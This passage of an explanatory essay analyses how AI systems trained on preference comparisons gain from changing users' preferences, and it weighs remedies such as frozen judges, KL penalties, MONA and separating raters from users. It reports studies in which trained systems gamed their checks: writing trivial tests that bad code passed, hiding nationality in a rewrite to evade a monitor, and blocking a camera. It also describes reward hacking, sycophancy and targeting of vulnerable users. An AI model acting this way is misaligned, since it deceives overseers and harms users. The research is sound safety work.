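If E moves at a constant speed v, the person's values end up trailing it by

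(1 + α/λ) · v/w

Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be v/w. At the default settings (α = λ = 0.1), the assistant doubles it. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the combined error of person and assistant rises with α at every positive value, so under their assumptions any fixed amount of pull does harm when conditions keep changing.

People in this model are unlikely to notice. They rely on the assistant less as its estimate moves away from their values, but that gap settles at v/λ, whatever α is. At the default settings, they would rely on it about 99.8% of the time while both fell behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and flattery that hides the gap makes it harder to escape.

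They also simulated populations of user-assistant pairs and suddenly changed the social conditions. Recovery took longer when α was higher, especially if the assistants updated slowly. In a run of 150 steps, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly from an extreme shock, while one with α = 0.5 remained far from the new conditions. Solving the two equations at the default w of 0.05 suggests that the second population would still recover, but slowly. In the long run, the remaining gap halves about every 32 steps at α = 0.1 and every 89 steps at α = 0.5, compared with 14 steps when the assistant has no influence. If λ is zero, which corresponds to a frozen judge, the gap never fully closes. At α = 0.1, the person's values would then move only a third of the way to the new conditions.

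These results depend heavily on the assumption that the assistant can only pull people towards their past and never persuades them of anything new. The model can therefore show the harm done by a judge that is out of date, but not by one that updates too readily. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt over time, but in the two-response example, retraining on current users moves a policy from mostly b to always b. The model also measures success by how well people's values fit social conditions. Tomašev and colleagues say that they aren't making an ethical claim and that resisting some social changes may be morally necessary. In such a case, a slower response could be better.

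### People as they would be without the model

The natural-shifts objective avoids one kind of lock-in by letting the judge change, but only as people would have changed without the model's influence. Suppose the share of people who prefer b would have risen from 30% to 60% over a year anyway. A judge frozen at the start would keep choosing a, while this one would switch to b. If preferences wouldn't have changed, both judges would keep choosing a. The policy can't affect the comparisons used on any given date, so the usual theorems still hold for the game played then.

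A developer could approximate this judge by recruiting, for every round, new raters who had never used the model. That would extend the earlier defence of fixed comparisons, which relied on keeping raters apart from users.

Path-specific objectives, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, follow a related idea. They give a system credit only for effects that travel along chosen causal paths. For a preference game, the developer would leave out the path that runs through people's tastes. In the example, the live win rate against a policy that always gives a was

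0.5 − 0.2q + 0.6q²

where q is the share of responses that are b. The last term comes entirely from the change in users' tastes. Without it, the win rate is 0.5 − 0.2q, which is highest when the policy never gives b.

Such a policy may still change people, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. The hope is that accidental changes will be milder than changes that training optimises. Farquhar and colleagues call a setting "stable" if this holds, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a simulated recommender system in the same work shows how it can fail. The safeguard also fails in Derek's case. Without the assistant he would have stayed ambitious, so an ambitious Derek judges every step, and he wants the assistant to push him into poetry.

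The word "natural" can also mislead, because people who have never used one company's model may have used another's. If rival chatbots had given everyone persuasive responses half the time, with the same effect on tastes, 60% of the supposedly unaffected raters would prefer b.

Carroll and colleagues' deeper objection is that this objective gives up on helping people improve beyond what they would have managed alone. If a smoker would never have quit without help, the version of him who judges his health assistant still smokes. A defender can reply that the developer at least isn't choosing people's values for them, but leaving the smoker as he is also has consequences.

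### No influence at all

The strictest rule allows only policies that leave people's preferences as they would otherwise have been. Such a policy can safely serve people's current preferences, because it can't raise its score by changing them. In the example, any nonzero q shifts the share who prefer b away from 30%, so q must be zero and the only permitted policy always gives a.

With more kinds of response, several policies might satisfy the rule, and the same comparison function would apply to all of them. If exposure changes tastes in proportion to how often people see each response, as in the example, any mixture of permitted policies is also permitted, and the minimax theorem applies to the restricted game. Otherwise, a mixture of two permitted policies can break the rule, and the restricted game may have no equilibrium.

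In practice the rule could prevent almost anything useful. Inaction was the only optimal policy in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined. Since a person's cognitive state includes beliefs, the rule would even stop a chatbot from correcting a factual mistake if the correction changed which answers the person preferred. Softer limits allow some influence, and a developer could also apply the strict rule to just a few subjects. For instance, a shopping assistant could be allowed to change what people know about washing machines but not their political preferences.

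### An ideal judge

Perhaps the judge should be an idealized person rather than anyone's actual self. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) aims for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, among other improvements. Ideal observer theory, which the philosopher Roderick Firth set out in 1952, appeals to an observer who knows everything. In a preference game, the developer would choose one comparison function P* to represent the idealized judge and train towards its equilibrium, however users' own preferences changed.

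If 20% of fully informed people would prefer b, this judge chooses a. If 60% would, perhaps because a persuasive answer gets people to act on good advice, it chooses b. We can't tell from the example which figure is right, because these fully informed people are hypothetical.

Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with a privileged judge that leads to good behaviour, but they doubt that a developer can find one. Correcting ordinary feedback for people's biases would require an accurate model of human error, and Carroll and colleagues cite earlier arguments that learning such biases is impossible in general. The developer also can't put people into the ideal state before asking them. Raters with time, sources and a summary of the counterarguments are closer to that state than raters who glance at two answers, although the developer then decides which sources and counterarguments they see.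 A privileged judge can also still reward influence, as ambitious Derek does if the developer treats his preferences as the true ones.

### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that doesn't favour any one of a person's possible selves. A policy must be "unambiguously desirable", meaning that it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. The objective accepts a qualifying policy if no other qualifying policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

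In the two-response example, each reachable self is a version of the population with its own tastes. If people's tastes reflect a share q' of persuasive responses, a policy that gives b with probability q beats inaction with probability

0.5 + q(0.6q' − 0.2)

This must be at least 0.5 for every q' from 0 to 1. At q' = 0 it equals 0.5 − 0.2q, which is below 0.5 unless q = 0. The preferences of people who have never met b therefore rule out any policy that gives b, leaving only the policy that always gives a.

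The rule sometimes allows an assistant to act. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The self who becomes a cook prefers cooking and the self who becomes a teacher prefers teaching, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career.

Carroll and colleagues leave the choice between such options to an arbitrary tie-break. A preference game offers a more principled way to choose. If there are finitely many selves, the developer can average their comparison functions, giving each some positive weight, and find the equilibrium among the policies that pass. No other passing policy can beat the equilibrium in one self's view and at least tie with it in everyone else's, because that policy would then win more than half the comparisons on average. The weights affect only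 this final choice, which comes after every self has had the chance to object.

The rule is still very cautious, because a self counts as reachable if any policy could produce it. The objections of a converted Bob count even if no sensible developer would deploy the policy that converts him. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would often recommend inaction in real settings and that such caution makes alignment trivial. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, but argue that if no action is clearly good, the developer should consider whether to build the system at all.

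Philosophers who study nudges (attempts to steer people's choices) have proposed less demanding tests. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) consider a nudge legitimate if people are better off by their own judgement afterwards. The persuasive response passes this test, since 90% of the people who have met only b prefer it. Richard Pettigrew (2022) objected that a manipulative nudge could also pass by changing people's preferences, and proposed that people should approve both before and after. The persuasive response fails Pettigrew's test because only 30% prefer it beforehand.

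### Letting earlier and later selves vote

A developer could let a person's earlier and later selves vote, rather than giving each a veto, and train the model towards the equilibrium of the preference game defined by their combined votes. No paper appears to propose this, but a developer who pools comparisons from new and long-standing users already does something similar.

Suppose a share s of the votes comes from people who have met only b, and the rest from people who have never met it. The share of votes for b is

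0.3(1 − s) + 0.9s = 0.3 + 0.6s

b wins once s is above 1/3.

Voting has an advantage over adding up rewards because neither version of Bob can outweigh the other by raising his scores. The equilibrium can also resolve cycles among the preferences of several selves.

But the model controls s. A policy that always gives b creates voters who have met b, and creates more of them if it attracts new users or keeps old ones for longer, while a policy that always gives a creates none. Suppose every user votes once before using the model and once after. If the model always gives b, then s is 1/2 and b wins with 60% of the votes. If it always gives a, nobody has met b and a wins with 70%. Both policies are self-consistent, just as they were when only current users judged.

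The developer could prevent the model from changing s by fixing the number of votes for each group. If earlier selves have more than two-thirds of the votes, b loses even when every later self has met only b. But the right quota depends on the question, because it takes less influence to reverse the result when people start out closer to evenly split. If 45% of people had preferred b at the start instead of 30%, b would win as soon as later selves had more than about 11% of the votes.

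Pettigrew defended a similar idea for individual decisions in 2019. He argued that people whose values change should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Carroll and colleagues call this a significant step forward, but they don't see how to choose the weights in practice. They note that reassessing the weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans. They also doubt that weights and values can be cleanly separated. For example, the −100 that the original Bob gives conspiracy theories may already reflect how little he cares about the happiness of a future Bob who believes them.

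L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that there is no rational basis for choices that change the self, and Pettigrew's answer did not convince her. Tomašev and colleagues summarise her view that some experiences are transformative, changing both what people know and who they are. If she is right, quotas can't solve one problem with the vote. People who have never used the model can judge one persuasive response, but they can't know what a year of such responses would be like. After living with them for a year they would know, but they would no longer have the outlook they started with.

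### When change is the purpose

Now suppose a is a tutor's finished answer to a homework problem and b is a series of hints that make the student do the work. With the same numbers as before, 30% of new students prefer hints, and 90% do after a term of receiving them. The initial-self, natural-shifts, no-influence and unanimity rules all choose the finished answer, but many teachers would choose the hints. As with Bob and Diana, we can't distinguish good influence from bad using the mathematics alone.

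Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to develop fairness and self-control, and public health programmes treat the desire to smoke as partly a product of addiction and misinformation. They also report from their earlier research that inaccurate ideas about learning can shape the kinds of education students prefer, and that correcting those ideas changes the preferences. AI systems can have similar effects. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short AI dialogues reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. A frozen judge made up of people who believed those theories might well have voted against the dialogues.

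The danger is paternalism. Diana may have good reasons to stay on the couch, and a company that profits from her exercise subscription is a poor judge of them. Even a well-meaning developer would have to decide which preferences are mistaken, often for millions of people who disagree about it.

Consent could help separate the student from the person the model has flattered. People who sign up for a course or for therapy often want it to change them, even if they dislike some of the sessions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a DR-MDP can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score the system's actions, not the change from one reward function to another. The developer could ask about these wishes in a separate question in the preference game. Raters would choose between a whole term of answers that leaves them as they are and a term of hints that teaches them to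 like hints. Many students who dislike hints might choose the second, but few people would knowingly sign up for flattery that makes honest answers seem cold to them. Paul's argument implies a limit on how well anyone can answer such a question, and the developer's description of each option could sway the result.

Preferences may also be the wrong standard. Carroll and colleagues cite *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, among works that question whether any single way to weigh a person's changing preferences is correct. They cite it again when they concede that reward functions may be a poor way to express norms. For a tutor, the relevant norm might be what a good teacher owes a student, which neither the new nor the experienced students' comparisons measure.

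### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran see a model's influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they don't look for a judge whom the model can't influence. In their view, people have several layers of preference, from passing wants to goals, identity and values. All of these layers change, and people form them partly through interaction with tools, institutions and each other, so any system that people use for long will influence them. They argue that alignment should govern how preferences develop as well as satisfy them.

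They sketch this as a control problem. The system maximises its estimate of a person's well-being over the whole course of their interaction, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence: total conflict between the person's layers of preference must stay below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: preferences must not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
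- Epistemic integrity: errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity best separates the tutor from the flatterer. It would allow honest hints and rule out a persuasive response that relied on false claims, but it would also allow a response that won people over by charm alone. Reflective endorsement wouldn't rule out that response either, because the final self is again the judge, and 90% of people who have met only b approve of b. Inner coherence limits the conflict between layers but doesn't settle which layer should give way. A system could achieve coherence either by helping Derek live up to his ambition or by talking him out of it.

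The constraints might work better together than alone, but Kanwal and Tran present no experiment to test this. They describe the framework as incomplete and leave open how to measure the layers, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. For a tutoring system, they suggest the baseline might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, because preserving those people's agency may then require intervention. A developer who accepts this exception has to decide which existing preferences the model may try to change.

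## Limiting what the policy can gain from influence

A developer who can't decide whose comparisons should count can use current users' comparisons and limit what the policy gains by changing those users' preferences.

### The KL penalty as a price

Most preference games already contain one such limit, the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the two-response example, suppose the reference policy gives the persuasive response b 10% of the time and the plain response a otherwise. A policy that always gives b then has a KL divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.303, and one that always gives a has log(1/0.9) = 0.105. If the payoff is the live win rate against a, always giving b scores higher when

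0.9 − 2.303τ > 0.5 − 0.105τ

This holds whenever the penalty weight τ is below 0.4/2.197, or about 0.18. Allowing mixed policies doesn't change the threshold. The best policy then gives b about 95% of the time when τ is just below the threshold and about 5% of the time when τ is just above it. When two policies compete before judges who have used both, a policy gains less from influence (0.1 instead of 0.4), so a weight of about 0.046 is enough.

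The penalty therefore discourages influence but doesn't forbid it. At τ = 0.008, the weight in the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, always giving b gains 0.4 and raises the penalty by less than 0.02 compared with always giving a. At that weight, the penalty would deter b only if the reference policy gave it less than once in 10²¹ responses. If b stands for every persuasive answer of some kind, no real starting model is likely to give it so rarely. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the penalty makes a response impossible only if the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero.

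The penalty also discourages influence less if the reference model already persuades people. If the reference model gives the persuasive response, b, half the time, the penalty doesn't favor either response, and if it gives b 90% of the time, the penalty favors b. A developer who uses the latest model as the reference for the next round can therefore weaken the penalty on influence with every release.

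A heavy penalty can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found reinforcement learning settings where training made reward hacking rarer than it was in the starting model. In one of them, raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only when the starting model behaves better than the model that training would produce without the penalty.

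A moderate penalty also doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a weaker judge with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it, and recommends correcting the reward directly. Correcting the reward doesn't help with influence, because the users really do prefer b by the time the developer asks them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers have stopped using the penalty.

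### Shorter horizons

A developer can also shorten the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues describe three effects. The policy can't learn influence that takes longer than the horizon. Influence that loses reward at first has less time to make up the loss, as with Bob, whose conversion was worthwhile only from the third step. But a short horizon can also leave the long-term harms of influence out of the total reward.

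Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example of a hidden downside. It gets more engagement at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, and rewards later fall. A recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead avoids it, so the shortest horizon is the harmful one here. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that changing the horizon isn't guaranteed to remove every influence incentive.

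In a preference game, even a long horizon may not discourage clickbait. Suppose 70% of trusting users prefer a clickbait answer to a plain one, but only 30% do once clickbait has misled them. The policy competes with a fixed rival that always gives plain answers, and users don't know which one wrote which answer. A policy that gives clickbait once and plain answers afterwards scores 0.7 the first time and 0.5 every time after that, because the loss of trust doesn't affect its score when it gives the same answer as its rival. However long the game lasts, its total is 0.2 higher than that of a policy that never misled anyone.

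A longer horizon helps if the policy can earn more from users who trust it. Suppose it can also give careful answers, which beat plain ones 60% of the time among trusting users but only tie among disillusioned ones. A policy that looks one step ahead still chooses clickbait. Over two steps, however, a careful answer followed by clickbait earns 1.3, while starting with clickbait earns at most 1.2. A policy that plans two steps ahead and replans at every step therefore keeps postponing the clickbait and never uses it. If training optimises whole conversations of fixed length, the highest-scoring policy uses clickbait only in the last reply.

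### MONA and far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep the protection of a short horizon without making the system short-sighted. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training considers one action at a time and chooses the action a in state s that maximises

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. A chatbot can therefore get credit for a good clarifying question before the user has answered it, but it gets no credit for what happens next.

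The experiments used three tasks in which an early step can corrupt a later evaluation. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards for each step.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then bad code that passed them | Scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code by hidden tests |
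| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewrite | Hid the nationality in the tone of the rewrite and used it | Decided about as well as possible without the nationality |
| Push one of two boxes into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and collected the reward twice | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps each. The third took place on a small grid, which let the researchers vary the horizon. Longer horizons made the cheating more common. In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both methods learned to avoid the penalty, so the monitor couldn't expose the cheating. The researchers exposed it by changing only the nationality on each application, which made the ordinary system's decisions much worse and left MONA's unaffected.

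Farquhar and colleagues also prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an instrumental control incentive on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. In a preference game played over conversations, MONA would therefore remove the credit that earlier turns receive from the final verdict. In the earlier example of two conversations judged by the people who had them, a persuasive opening was worth more than a neutral one (0.6 against 0.5) only because it led to a conversation that won. MONA would reward each opening according to what the overseer thought of it at the time.

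Part of the problem returns when the policy can influence the overseer whose approval it is trained on. The policy can still gain by convincing the overseer that an action will help, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy within a single reply. If users are the overseers, the policy isn't rewarded for changing how they judge its next reply. But if their tastes do change, the next reply still has to suit them, and so does the next model if the developer trains it on their approval.

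The gain from influence also depends on what the developer asks the overseer. If the question is which response users will eventually prefer, an honest and accurate overseer will answer that 90% of people who receive b will come to prefer it. The approval then includes the whole gain from influence, even though training looks only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar failure in the loan task, where an overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the cheating without understanding it. In an experiment, they based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model completed the task, and the hidden nationality came back.

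MONA gives up some performance by design. An agent trained with it can't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer fails to appreciate, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and they advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. None of their tasks involved human preferences that change, so the evidence for using MONA against influence comes from the incentive analysis and from similar kinds of cheating.

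### Penalising measured changes

A more direct approach is to estimate how a policy would change people and penalize it for that change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated users. Each user has a preference vector u and values an item x at the dot product u·x. At every step, the recommender shows a selection of items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences may change.

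A recommender never observes preferences, so the researchers trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and a fixed formula converts those preferences into predicted choices. The network can then simulate how the same users would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

To decide which changes to penalise, the paper defines "safe shifts". One version is no change from a user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would happen under a recommender that selects items at random, a stand-in for having no recommender. The training objective adds up the value of the chosen items according to three sets of preferences:

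u_current·x + ν₁·(u_initial·x) + ν₂·(u_random·x)

With both weights set to 1, and with access to the simulated users' true preferences, the results were:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
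| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. It satisfied their new preferences but was worse than useless by their original ones. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which is a lot for a company that earns money from engagement.

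The method still worked when the researchers replaced the true users with the learned model. The model estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender trained in simulation, against a true 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised one, against a true 15.52. It ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues also chose a simulated environment in which a recommender would benefit from changing people, and assumed a known link between preferences and choices, although the estimates were robust to some error in that link.

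In a preference game, the same objective would add three win rates, one from current users, one from people as they were at the start and one from people who never used the model. In the two-response example, the last two groups have the same preferences. A policy that always gives response a scores 0.5 with each group, or 1.5 in total. A policy that always gives response b scores 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3, which is also 1.5. Weights of 1 on the last two win rates are therefore just enough to remove the incentive to give b, and with lower weights b scores higher. Like the KL penalty, this method applies a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh, but it penalizes effects on people rather than unusual text.

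### A limit on total influence

The bounded-influence constraint of Kanwal and Tran sets a limit instead of a price. At each time t, it measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

The sum of these distances over the whole interaction must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap δ_max. The cap limits only the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change, so a policy could open the whole permitted gap in one step. A lasting change also counts against the budget again at every step, so a tutor who teaches a student something permanent would eventually exhaust any fixed budget.

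A hard limit on influence can still work where a weak penalty fails. In the two-response example, let Δ be the change in the share of people who prefer b, which is 0.6q for a policy that gives b with probability q. The policy's live win rate against a exceeds 0.5 only when q is above 1/3, which means the share has moved by more than 20 percentage points. Any cap on Δ below 20 points therefore leaves the plain response as the best policy. The necessary cap depends on how many people prefer b at the start. If 45% did, and exposure still raised the share in a straight line to 90%, the win rate would exceed 0.5 once the share had moved by more than 5 points.

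Averages can also hide concentrated harm. Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to target the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable. A 60-point change in 2% of users moves the population average by only 1.2 points. A developer would need to apply the limit to each person, or at least to the groups most at risk, though estimates for small groups are less precise.

### Estimating the baseline for a chatbot

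Both methods require an estimate of what people would have preferred without the model. Random recommendations are a reasonable baseline for a video app, but random text would not be a neutral baseline for a chatbot. A developer could instead run a randomised trial, like the direct test outlined earlier, in which one group goes without the model for some weeks. The developer could then estimate the model's influence by comparing that group's choices with those of users.

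A developer can use such a trial to decide whether to keep a model in use, but trials are too slow to guide training, which involves evaluating thousands of slightly different policies. To guide training, the developer would need a learned model of how users change, like the one for recommenders, and periodic trials to check it. Another problem with the trial is that people in the held-out group may switch to a rival chatbot, which could change their tastes in the same direction.

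Delayed judgements offer an easier comparison. In the browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, participants attributed their revised ratings to checking sources or outcomes rather than simply to the passage of time. A later judgement can therefore correct a false impression that the chatbot gave. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method around this idea. A simulated user asks a shopping chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. Before the user rates the chatbot, another language model simulates what happens after the purchase. The user might learn, for example, that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the chatbot promised.

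Liang and colleagues measured true benefit separately from satisfaction. A purchase that failed to meet the user's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to the lowest for a suitable item. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but true benefit fell below zero. Training with simulated hindsight raised both. The main simulations used Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the paper reports that hindsight also did better in a study with human participants.

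This conflicts with the advice of Farquhar and colleagues, who want approval to be independent of outcomes because a system can learn to manipulate outcomes. They would keep relying on the overseer's foresight and deal with individual misleading replies by other means. Which approach suits a preference game depends on what the model has changed. Hindsight works well if, as Liang and colleagues assume, the chatbot distorts only the user's expectations and the user's underlying preferences stay fixed. But if months of use have changed the user's tastes, a later judgement reflects the new tastes and may reward influence more than an immediate judgement would.

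Having people stop using the model during the delay would help if their tastes then return to what they were. But a developer can't assume tastes will recover, and people who rely on a chatbot at work may refuse to stop.

### Keeping raters away from the model

The remaining option is to keep the people the model influences from judging it. If raters have never used the model and users' ratings stay out of the training data, a policy cannot win comparisons by changing its users, though it may still change them as a side effect. No published experiment appears to have tested this by training a policy on the same preference game twice, once with users' comparisons and once with outsiders'.

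Outsiders know less than the person who asked the question. They can't tell whether the advice suited that person's circumstances, so the developer also loses some useful information by removing the harmful incentive.

The separation weakens as the model spreads. Suppose the deployed model always gives b, and a share m of newly recruited raters already use it. The share of raters who prefer b is then

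0.3 + 0.6m

If 20% of raters use the model, 42% prefer b, and retraining returns to the plain response. If 50% use it, 60% prefer b, and retraining keeps the persuasive response. The model influences the rater pool through raters who use it, even if the developer has never trained on user ratings. Retraining still doesn't reward candidate policies for influence they might have in future, but its target comes from the preferences of people whom the previous model has already changed.

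Screening out raters who use chatbots creates a different bias. Suppose 30% of the population preferred the persuasive answer, b, from the start. Half the population then adopts the model, including two-thirds of those who preferred b. Only 20% of the people who don't adopt it prefer b. These raters are free of the model's direct influence, but they underrepresent the original preference for b.

A developer could reduce this bias by asking all new users to compare a few pairs of responses before their first conversation. This would include people who choose to use the model, at a point when AI has had little influence on their tastes. But as adoption grows, more new users will have already used a rival chatbot or read messages that friends and colleagues wrote with the model's help.
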